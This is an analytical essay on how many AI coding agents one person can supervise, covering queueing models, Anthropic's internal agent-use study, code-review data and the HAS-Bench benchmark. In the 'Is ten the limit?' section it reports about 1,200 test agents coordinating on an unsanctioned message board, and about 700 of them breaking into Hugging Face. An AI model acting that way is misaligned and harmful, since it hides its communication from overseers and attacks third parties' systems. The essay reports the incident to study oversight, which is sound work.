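Faster agents don't raise this ceiling. If a better model converted a module in 15 minutes, she could still review only 12 an hour, but her fan-out would fall because four agents would now keep her fully occupied. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, observed this effect with simulated robots. People kept an average of 4.4 robots of one type going at the slowest speed, but only 1.6 when the same robots moved five times as fast. Olsen and Goodrich also note that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down. A high fan-out is therefore a poor goal in itself, and throughput is a better one.

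The threshold matters too. If the engineer also wants to check each module halfway through, her agents can run for only 15 minutes without her. Her fan-out drops to four, and because each module now takes two 5-minute checks, her ceiling drops to six modules an hour.

Olsen and Wood leave out the "plus one" and divide a robot's activity time, the time it makes progress after a command, by the interaction time. The difference depends on whether the robot keeps working during the interaction. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so its activity time includes the interaction, but a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. A coding agent also stops while its module is under review, so Olsen and Wood's formula gives the engineer a fan-out of six. Both answers are right, because she has seven agents and six of them are working while she reviews the seventh's module.

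Olsen and Wood tested their formula in races with cash prizes, in which eight people at a time used up to 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. They could not measure interaction time directly because most of it is spent thinking, so they calculated it from the other two quantities and checked whether it stayed the same when only the robots' intelligence changed. It stayed nearly constant, between 2.8 and 3.1, while fan-out rose from 1.5 with the simplest robots to 5.1 with the cleverest. In a maze with fewer obstacles, fan-out with the cleverest robots reached 9.1. Even with the same controls, the number of robots a person could run therefore depended on the robots and the terrain.

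### When agents have to wait

The formula assumes that the engineer turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for the time that unmanned aircraft spend waiting for their operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a finished module waits 5 minutes on average, the engineer's fan-out falls from seven to 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4.

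To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated aircraft through two half-hour missions. Some aircraft waited because the operator was busy with another one, and some because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. When the researchers put the waits from the harder mission into their formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the operator's support software. The experiment did not measure capacity itself, because everyone supervised four aircraft throughout. Only three people used each version of the software.

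The 36% loss occurred with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. It backfired because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

The correction's weakness is that it treats every minute of waiting as a minute of the person's time lost. This is roughly true for unnoticed waits, since Cummings and Mitchell counted them only when the operator was doing nothing else. If the engineer's 5-minute waits are unnoticed ones, she loses 5 minutes per module on top of the 5 she spends reviewing it, and her ceiling drops to about six modules an hour. But if modules wait because she is busy reviewing others, she loses no time and the ceiling is still 12. In that case, four is the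 most agents she can run while keeping the waits short, but she would finish more modules with seven.

The importance of a short wait depends on what the agent does in the meantime. An aircraft that needs a new course may fly into danger. A coding agent waiting for review of a finished module sits idle but does no harm. If the engineer instead monitors agents as they work, an agent that has gone wrong keeps going until she notices, so she has good reason to run fewer agents than when she reviews finished modules.

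### What random arrivals do

The agents' average wait depends on how many of them the engineer runs and how irregularly they finish, so she can't choose it directly. The standard queueing model for this is the finite-source queue, also called the machine-repair model because it describes a mechanic who looks after a fixed set of machines that break down at random.

In the migration, the agents are the machines and the engineer is the mechanic. If working times average 30 minutes, review times average 5 minutes, and both follow an exponential distribution, most times are shorter than average and a few are much longer. How long an agent has already worked then doesn't help predict how soon it will finish.

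Suppose there are *N* agents, and let *p*<sub>*n*</sub> be the share of time in which *n* of them are with the engineer, one under review and the others waiting. The remaining *N* − *n* agents are working, so another finishes at a rate of (*N* − *n*)/30 per minute. The engineer completes reviews at a rate of 1/5 per minute. In the long run the number of agents with her must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back, so

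*p*<sub>*n*</sub> × (*N* − *n*)/30 = *p*<sub>*n*+1</sub> × 1/5

and therefore *p*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *p*<sub>*n*</sub> × (*N* − *n*)/6.

With seven agents, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 7/6 of *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> is 6/6 of *p*<sub>1</sub>, and so on up to *p*<sub>7</sub>. The eight shares add up to 5.40 × *p*<sub>0</sub>. They must also add up to 1, so *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.185. The engineer has nothing to review for 18.5% of the time, and she finishes 12 × (1 − 0.185) = 9.8 modules an hour. The same calculation for other numbers of agents gives:

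| Agents | Modules per hour | Share of time the engineer is busy | Average wait before review | Hours for 400 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 | 53% | 2.7 min | 63 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 64% | 4.1 min | 52 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 81% | 7.9 min | 41 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 96% | 17.3 min | 35 |
| 15 | 12.0 | over 99% | 40.1 min | 33 |

If agents finished on a perfect schedule, seven would keep the supervisor busy for the whole hour. Because they finish at random times, she sometimes gets three modules at once and sometimes has nothing to review, and she can't make up the idle time later. Three more agents fill most of the idle time. Going from ten agents to fifteen adds only half a module an hour, because she has little idle time left, and more than doubles the wait. Once she is always busy, each extra agent adds one review to the queue, so every module waits about 5 minutes longer.

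The corrected fan-out is also a cautious limit. With four agents, the wait of 2.7 minutes in the table gives a fan-out of 4.9, so four are acceptable. Adding a fifth raises the wait to 4.1 minutes and lowers the fan-out to 4.3, which is fewer than the five agents running. An engineer who followed the formula would therefore stop at four agents and finish about two thirds as many modules as she could with seven.

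With ten agents, shortening the reviews would raise output more than adding another agent. An eleventh agent would add about a quarter of a module an hour. If clearer reports let the supervisor review a module in 4 minutes instead of 5, her output would rise by two modules an hour, provided she still caught as many faults.

The model assumes exponential times, which is probably pessimistic for work as repetitive as this migration. With more regular times, seven agents should yield between 9.8 and 12 modules an hour. However, the model also assumes that the engineer does nothing but review. Real engineers have meetings and don't work at night, so real waits may be far longer.

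### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a review takes 5 minutes however many agents there are. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing which one to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. The first two should grow with the number of robots. In the races with robots of different speeds, the calculated interaction effort per robot was about 40% higher when people ran 4.4 robots than when they ran 1.6. If running ten agents lengthened the engineer's reviews by the same proportion, to 7 minutes, her ceiling would be 8.6 modules an hour, which is less than she would complete with seven agents and 5-minute reviews.

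Fan-out also assumes independent tasks. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent only if no robot can do another's job and none depends on another's performance. Coding agents often don't meet this definition because two tasks can change the same file. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eleven split up their code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work. One found that reconciling the results of overlapping tasks took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

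Requests also differ in urgency, but in the model a minute of waiting counts the same whether an agent has a question about page layout or a request to delete customer records. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replace the single formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the rest of the team. Suppose one of the engineer's seven agents works on the payment modules and needs her after 15 minutes instead of 30. Attending to the other six takes her 30 minutes, so that one agent makes the team fail the test.

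Most worryingly, the model assumes that the engineer reviews as carefully with 15 agents as with four. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The engineer is below that mark with five agents (see the table), but six would keep her busy 74% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found signs that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity, although their evidence comes from simulated operators. The 70% figure comes from research on operators of automated systems, so it may not apply exactly to code review. But if it is even roughly right, the engineer should run about five agents and accept 7.7 modules an hour, since the harm from a missed fault can easily outweigh the time a hurried review saves.

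### What people manage in practice

The developers Long and colleagues interviewed most often ran three sessions at once. Their individual maximums were generally between three and eight, though one had given small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions. They started extra sessions mainly to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first, which is how neglect time works in the formula. They also described sessions waiting unnoticed. The signals they most reliably missed were errors and requests for clarification, which needed immediate attention.

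Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot to deal with these problems. It works out which tasks depend on each other or change the same files, proposes how to divide them among agents, logs each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers from the researchers' own company worked on two small projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without, for up to 20 minutes each. Each project had six tickets, or short descriptions of a change to make. The developers could run as many agents as they liked in both conditions, and the researchers varied which condition came first and which project was used with each.

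| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Tickets per minute rose by 63%, but peak concurrency rose by only 41%, so the agents probably also spent less time waiting. This fits the developers' ratings of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them, which rose from 3.6 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale. The comparison may understate ParallelPilot's effect, because six of the eight developers who used it first said they later applied what they had learned from it when they worked without it.

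Whether they supervised the agents well is much less clear. Neither condition required them to review or merge code, and the researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a change. This helps explain how they could finish a ticket every 2¼ minutes, more than twice as fast as the engineer's ceiling. Ratings of control over the agents and of success in redirecting them did not improve significantly. The experiment shows that a better display helps people keep more agents busy on short tasks. Because it left out the review that sets the engineer's ceiling, it can't show how many agents they could have supervised while checking the work. Fifteen of the 16 participants rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so practised users might manage more.

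Company data from everyday work show even less concurrency. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of Claude Code use. About 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once, and 4.7% reached four or more. Even that top group spent over 80% of their active time with only one agent running. Jellyfish suggests people hit an "attention barrier" above two agents.

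Short tasks could also produce this pattern. The median turn in Anthropic's study of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. If a person takes another 45 seconds to read the result and write the next instruction, fan-out is 45/45 + 1 = 2, even for someone with unlimited attention. Many of the users also barely used the tool. Those who never ran more than one session had a median of 0.7 active hours over the 30 days.

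The data have a more basic limit for hierarchies, because Jellyfish Research counted sessions and could not count the sub-agents inside them. The engineer with one lead agent and ten coding agents would appear to be running a single agent. The figures measure how many conversations people hold at once, which can be far fewer than the number of agents working.

One person had already supervised far more robots in a military trial. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held field exercises at Army urban training sites for its OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used them to study the commander's workload in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions, as Adams explains in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person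 Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

One person could hardly have attended to 100 robots individually, because at 30 seconds each, every robot would have had to run without help for nearly 50 minutes between turns. One instruction probably moved many robots, much as one instruction to a lead agent can move ten coding agents. The trial is good evidence that a person can direct a group of that size through a mission, but weaker evidence that the person knows what each robot is doing.

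### Is ten the limit?

Davenport (September 2026) argues in the essay *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that a human in the loop can ensure good behaviour only in a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", though he offers no data for that number. In larger groups, he writes, no person or group of people could keep track of everything the agents do, and he wants to outlaw large swarms.

The estimate is reasonable for how many agents one person can keep busy while checking all their work. The engineer's fan-out is seven, the developers in the ParallelPilot experiment peaked at about three, and nearly all the interviewees had stayed at eight or below. But no fixed number is right in general, because fan-out depends on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. With 45-second turns, ten agents are far too many. If each agent could work for two hours and then needed 5 minutes of attention,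 the formula would give 25.

Davenport's claim about groups of people is wrong if the agents are independent, since a second engineer who takes half the modules lets the company review twice as many. But the agents in his main example were not independent. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. To follow such a group, a supervisor has to know what passes between the agents as well as what each one does. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,200 form more than 700,000, so hiring supervisors in proportion to the number of agents would not keep up with the number of pairs. Fan-out can't measure this problem because it applies only to independent agents.

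Fan-out can also rise without the person knowing any more about the work. Suppose the engineer stops reviewing every module and reviews only the one in five that is escalated to her. Each agent then works for 150 minutes between her reviews, and by the formula she can run 31 agents. She would never look at the other four fifths of the modules, which is the situation Davenport objects to.

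## Does waiting for people limit what agent systems produce?

In the migration, fifteen agents produce barely more than ten, because nearly all the extra work ends up waiting for the engineer. Anthropic's own paper, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), similarly calls human attention the bottleneck for what the company's agents produce. If that is right, better or more numerous agents would add little until people had more attention to give.

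### What Anthropic measured

The study, published in October 2026, draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for different jobs, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary by 박정환, explains how the researchers defined each measure. 박정환 adds that Anthropic released only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

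By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and in the research organisation they worked 19. The researchers calculated human hours by multiplying headcount by a 40-hour week. They counted only agents in interactive sessions that employees ran themselves, but included the hours of every sub-agent in those sessions. An engineer who runs a lead agent and ten coding agents for an hour could therefore contribute eleven agent hours, so the ratio doesn't mean that the average employee follows six conversations at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agent hours first passed human hours in March, but according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the March count also included autonomous agents, so it isn't comparable with the August count.

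Output also rose. By the time of the study, engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) per person as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals per person, and the company processed more contracts.

Because Anthropic also tripled in size within a year, the researchers tried to isolate the effect of agents by following individual engineers. They compared 192 who adopted agents with 74 who did not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. This comparison controls for stable differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Adopters added much more code after they started using agents. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code the same person had written by hand in the same month and directory.

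Yet the agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted each token, the unit in which a model produces text, into 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the results by department:

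| Department | Hours per person to read a week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed reading speed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. A week has only 168 hours, so no engineer could read it all. The true reading time may be longer, since people usually read code more slowly than prose. But the estimate covers everything agents write, and nobody needs to read all of it. An agent may describe five failed approaches before finding one that works, and the engineer may need to read only about that one.

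Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing their agents. This "meta-work" includes tasks such as writing reusable instructions for agents, planning or reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29%. An automated classifier estimated these shares from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. They are shares of sessions, not of working hours.

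One of the tools employees built is an agent that triages requests from other agents. Triage is useful because the agents, as one engineer put it, are like children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

### Does idle time show a bottleneck?

Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, accepts that people are the bottleneck at Anthropic, but observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This objection is more serious than he makes it, because idle agents are a large part of the evidence for the bottleneck. An agent waiting for a message writes nothing, so it uses almost no computing power, and the chips can serve another session in the meantime. Like an office printer, an agent can be idle because nobody needs it at that moment, so idleness alone doesn't show a shortage of people.

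The 80% also depends on which waits the researchers counted. The count of agent hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If the waiting figure has no such limit, nights and weekends could account for much of it. For example, an engineer who leaves a session open at 6 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. the next day adds 15 hours of waiting. If the agent worked for two hours in that session, it was idle 88% of the time. Some of the waiting agents will also have finished their work.

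Short waits are also hard to interpret. The median turn in Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. If someone then takes three minutes to read the result, think and reply, the agent is idle 80% of the time. In the migration, the engineer would need 30 agents for them to be idle that much. The same share of idle time can therefore come from an ordinary conversation with one agent or from having far more agents than one person can supervise.

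A better test would measure accepted output, the work that passes a company's checks before being used. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints to software development. According to this theory, speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck doesn't raise the whole system's output. If human attention is the bottleneck, accepted output should rise when a company adds attention and stay about the same when it adds agents.

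The queueing model of the migration shows the difference. Suppose the company can add either one agent or a second engineer who shares the reviews:

| Current agents | Modules per hour now | With one more agent | With a second engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| 15 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 21.6 |

With four agents, adding another agent raises output more than adding another engineer, even though each agent already spends a fifth of its time waiting or under review. With fifteen agents, only adding an engineer raises output. Agents are idle some of the time in both cases, so a company can't tell from the presence of idle time whether to add an agent or an engineer.

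None of Anthropic's main figures provides this test. The rise in commits even suggests that attention isn't the limit, since output grew as the company used more agents. If engineers' hours stayed about the same, each commit now gets roughly a fifth of the attention a commit got in December 2025. Either attention wasn't the limit then, or engineers have since learned to give each change much less of it. In the second case, attention could still limit output, but how much would depend on how closely engineers choose to examine each change.

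The comparison of 192 adopters with 74 other engineers doesn't show whether human attention limits what agents produce either. It measures whether agents raise output, which they could do even with such a limit. The engineers also chose when to adopt agents, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone about to start a large coding project has a good reason to begin using agents that month, and would have written more code anyway.

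A randomised trial shows how much waiting for people can matter. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes how the company recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave Claude Code to 400 of them at random. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Researchers who had adopted agents by choice did produce more research than those who had not. This may be because productive researchers adopt new tools earlier, but the early adopters had also had longer to learn, and six months is a short time to finish a paper.

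Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells these agents. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), a January article about an earlier company study of AI and jobs, noted that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. A finding that people can't keep up with its agents suits that interest. The trial's failure to find more papers is easier to take at face value because it doesn't suit that interest.

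### Longer queues in code review

Better evidence comes from the step after the agents finish, because someone usually has to accept their work then. In many software companies, a developer submits each change as a pull request, and colleagues review it before merging it into the shared code.

Faros, which sells software that tracks engineering teams, is a common source for the claim that review has become the bottleneck. Its 2025 report covered over 10,000 developers. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers on teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while reviews took 91% longer. Faros found no measurable company-wide improvement.

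These figures imply a much longer review queue. By Little's law, the average number of changes in review equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the average time each one takes. If both figures describe the same changes, the number in review rose to about 3.8 times its earlier level (1.98 × 1.91). Review delayed the work, but almost twice as many changes were still merged.

Review looks more like a true bottleneck in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers. Merges per developer rose by only 16%, while the median time in review rose more than fivefold. This resembles the case of the engineer with fifteen agents, where extra work mostly adds to the wait. Faros suspects that review is holding back merges, but it warns against reading the two reports as a trend because they cover different samples.

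The 2026 report also found that developers completed 66% more epics, or large features, which is hard to reconcile with a review step that lets little more work through. Faros compared each team's quarters of lowest AI adoption with its quarters of highest adoption, so anything else that changed between those quarters could also have affected the results. It also reported only statistically significant changes, which tends to leave out measures that barely moved.

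Some of the extra review time has little to do with a shortage of reviewers. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that the median wait for a first review rose 157%, while the time in review rose 442%. More reviewers would mainly shorten the wait for a first review. The average pull request also grew by 51%, and larger changes take longer to understand.

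An independent study supports part of the vendor's account. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses Jellyfish data on 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23% and lines of code by 30%. But the number of finished issues (tasks whose code has gone live) did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The finished issues don't seem to have become bigger either.

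Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, because reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. This is the best evidence here that review limits useful output, because it tracks the work after it is merged, but nobody tested whether adding reviewers would raise finished output. If agents write code that needs more correction, the quality of that code may limit output as much as reviewers' time does.

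One company raised its output despite its queue for human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm that had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output using AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had slightly more than doubled. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and can't say how much of the rest was due to AI.

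The company's number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

These figures mean that the number of pull requests with a human comment grew about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), almost in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Careful human review therefore grew mainly as the company added reviewers. A person could manage far more than three such reviews a month, so the limit was probably how much time reviewers gave to the job.

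Human attention may have limited review at this company, but it didn't limit merges, because the company began requiring less of that attention. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reverted, but a revert rate misses many kinds of fault, and they had no measure of finished features. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found a smaller gain at Microsoft, where engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. She cautions that a merged change is not the same as the value it delivers. A company could therefore double its merges without doubling what its customers get.

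In public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, agent-written changes merged faster than human-written ones in every month covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). They were also less likely to get a review, although that gap was narrowing. These differences are unadjusted, so simpler changes or lighter review could explain the faster merges. In contrast, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, after adjusting for author, month and size.

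Pull request data may also become less informative about human review. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The web browser project Ladybird now accepts code only from its maintainers, and Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool called Delta in which developers review changes within their conversations with agents. Pull requests don't record the reviews done in Delta, so the recorded rate of human review can fall more than the actual rate.

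### Security flaws and unfinished research

Queues can also form outside the company that runs the agents. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic used an advanced model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found tens of thousands of potential security flaws. *Every Agentic AI Teams Needs a Critic, Skeptic, Objector, and Curmudgeon* (Moore, 2026) describes how work then piled up at the next steps, where people had to verify and rank the flaws, report them to the projects' maintainers, and fix them.

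If the maintainers are already busy, another thousand reports may not lead to any more repairs. They may even lead to fewer, since each false alarm takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. Anthropic can't solve this by supervising its own agents differently, but it can help by checking reports before sending them or by including a tested repair.

Research projects may pile up in the same way. The social scientists in Anthropic's trial started more projects without submitting more papers, so some of the extra projects may be stuck at a later step. More human attention doesn't clear every research backlog, though. A biologist with 50 new hypotheses may be waiting for laboratory equipment or for cells to grow.

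### Four kinds of waiting

Even when agents really are waiting for people, moving the overseer to another position helps with only some of the delays. It depends on what the agents need:

| What the agents need | Example in the migration | Would moving the engineer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An agent wants to run a command that changes customer records | Yes. Under monitoring it would not have to ask, but she could no longer count on stopping it in time |
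| Information | An agent can't tell how the payment code should round amounts | Partly. Better direction would answer some questions in advance |
| Review | Forty finished modules need a check before release | Yes. With only an audit they could go live at once, but so could their faults |
| An organisational decision | The company hasn't decided whether it may delete the old records | No. The engineer has no authority to decide |

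Anthropic's 80% can include all of these. An engineer who reads such a figure and stops approving individual actions may find that little changes.

Suppose a batch of forty modules takes 150 hours from start to release. The agents work for 30 of those hours. They wait 15 hours for permission, 15 for information and 30 for review, and then the batch waits 60 hours for the company's next release meeting. Work and waiting never overlap, so the batch spends 80% of the time waiting.

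If the engineer moves from action approval to monitoring and all the waits for permission disappear, the batch takes 135 hours, 10% less than before. Doubling the agents' speed instead would save the same 15 hours. If the engineer also stops reviewing before release, the batch takes 105 hours, more than half of which is still spent waiting for the meeting. These figures are invented, but a company could collect real ones by recording why each wait began and what ended it.

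An agent can also seem to be waiting for permission when it needs information. For example, it may ask whether it should apply a certain rounding rule because it doesn't know which rule is right. If the engineer turns off approvals, the agent no longer waits, but it still doesn't know the right rule, so it may guess. If it guesses wrong, someone has to spend time correcting the error during review, or the error goes unnoticed.

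Organisational decisions seem to be taking more of people's time at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and that the increase is 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Growth accounts for part of the overall rise. Hochstein reports that the researchers also suggest engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion. An engineer's agents may sit idle during these meetings, but her decisions there may be worth more than an extra hour of their work.

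Other companies also describe organisational change as important. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, which covered bottlenecks among other topics. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. They were all Anthropic customers, so their answers can't show how common this is. But the answers suggest that some companies gained most from changing who does what, a larger change than having people approve fewer actions.

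Hiring fewer junior engineers could eventually make human attention scarcer. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, who have most of the judgement that agents still lack.

In the migration, the engineer could stop approving commands immediately. To shorten the 60-hour wait for a release, the company would have to hold the meeting more often or let her release ordinary modules without a meeting.

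## Does human participation make agents' work better and safer?

Moving the engineer out of the agents' way would speed up the migration, but it could also make the result worse, depending on what she contributes. She might supply information the agents lack, such as how the payment code should round amounts. She might improve quality by finding a fault in a converted module and having an agent fix it. Or she might prevent harm by refusing a command that deletes customer records.

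Experiments often combine these contributions into one figure for "human participation", but a company would have to replace each one differently. The company could put some of the missing information in the instructions and use tests or other agents to find some of the faults. Preventing the deletion would require a person or system that can stop the command before it runs.

### The same tasks with and without a person

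In *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks under different levels of human participation. The benchmark has 397 tasks in six domains: retail, airline and telecom customer service, coding, research and bargaining. It represents each system as a graph with people and agents as nodes. The links specify who may assign work to others, ask them questions or intervene in their actions.

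People and agents interact through three channels:

- Clarification supplies information before an agent commits to a plan or an action.
- Feedback assesses or corrects something an agent has already produced.
- Control decides whether an action goes ahead, how, and who carries it out.

A message's channel depends on its effect, not its wording. Telling an agent not to send an email that is about to go out is control, while telling it that the draft is too informal is feedback.

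The benchmark has five levels of participation, and Wu and colleagues tested three. Under full automation (A1), all three channels are closed and the agent has no information about anyone it could ask. Under equal partnership (A3), the channels are open, but the person mostly responds to the agent's requests. At the agent-assisted level (A4), the person also takes the initiative.

Five models attempted every task once under full automation and once under equal partnership. Equal partnership raised the share of tasks solved by 8.4 percentage points on average. That average weights each domain equally, although coding has 115 tasks and bargaining only 27. Weighting each task equally gives an increase of 8.6 points.

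The model that gained most by the paper's average was GPT-4.1, at 16.9 points. Its published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Domain | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a person | Failed alone, solved with a person | Solved alone, failed with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 |
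| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 141 | 73 | 22 |

GPT-4.1 solved 73 tasks it had failed alone, but failed 22 of the 90 it had solved alone. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, because it attempted each task only once at each level.

Chance could also explain why GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each solved two fewer airline tasks. DeepSeek-V3 also solved five fewer telecom tasks. In all three cases the average partial credit rose, so the agents met more of the requirements overall but completed fewer tasks.

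For the other models, the benefit of a person's help depended on how well the agent could use it. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest, did not improve. In its coding sessions, the person took 41% of the steps, yet the model produced something to assess in only 36% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 doubled its success rate in coding, from 26% to 52%, but solved no research tasks at either level. It submitted a proposal for most of them after hardly consulting the person.

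All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents would solve many more of these tasks alone. People would have less to correct, but even a much better model has no access to preferences that nobody has stated.

### Who plays the person?

The people in HAS-Bench are simulated by GPT-4.1, based on a description of what each person wants, knows and will accept. On a sample of 60 tasks, Wu and colleagues also had three other models play the person. The agent, also GPT-4.1, always did better with a simulated person than alone, but the gain ranged from 11.7 to 25 points depending on which model played the person.

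The person's manner also affected the success rate. Wu and colleagues tested three personalities in each domain, which in coding were a novice, a senior reviewer and someone in a great hurry. Switching between them changed the success rate by 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining. In coding and bargaining, this change was larger than GPT-4.1's gain from having a person involved at all.

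Human reviewers checked 79 of the scenarios and judged 91% of them realistic and workable, but nobody compared the simulated people's behaviour with that of real people. An earlier experiment, *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), made such a comparison by having a single agent work with either a simulated or a real partner on travel plans, data analysis and surveys of related research. Similar problems arose with both. Communication broke down in 65% of the sessions with real people and 80% of those with simulated ones, for example because the agent ignored a message or didn't report what it had done.

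But the real people always got a result, while the simulated ones often ran out of steps. With a simulated partner, GPT-4o's finished travel plans scored 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.59 when it worked alone, but it finished only 74% of the plans instead of 87%. If unfinished plans score zero, its average was lower with the partner (0.49) than alone (0.52).

Experiments with simulated people can therefore understate the value of participation, because simulated people don't insist on getting a result. They can also overstate it, because simulated people don't tire of answering questions, so the experiments can't capture approval fatigue.

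### What happens when the person takes the initiative?

Wu and colleagues tested the agent-assisted level only with GPT-4.1, and only in coding and research. The success rate rose from 52% to 63% in coding and from 67% to 70% in research. When the person took the initiative, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership succeeded, and 13 that had succeeded failed.

Most of the benefit came from coding, where the person rescued 19 tasks and broke 6. In research, the person rescued 8 and broke 7, a net gain of one task out of 30. A model attributed seven of the 13 broken tasks to input that came too early, six to redundant or distracting input, and none to misleading input.

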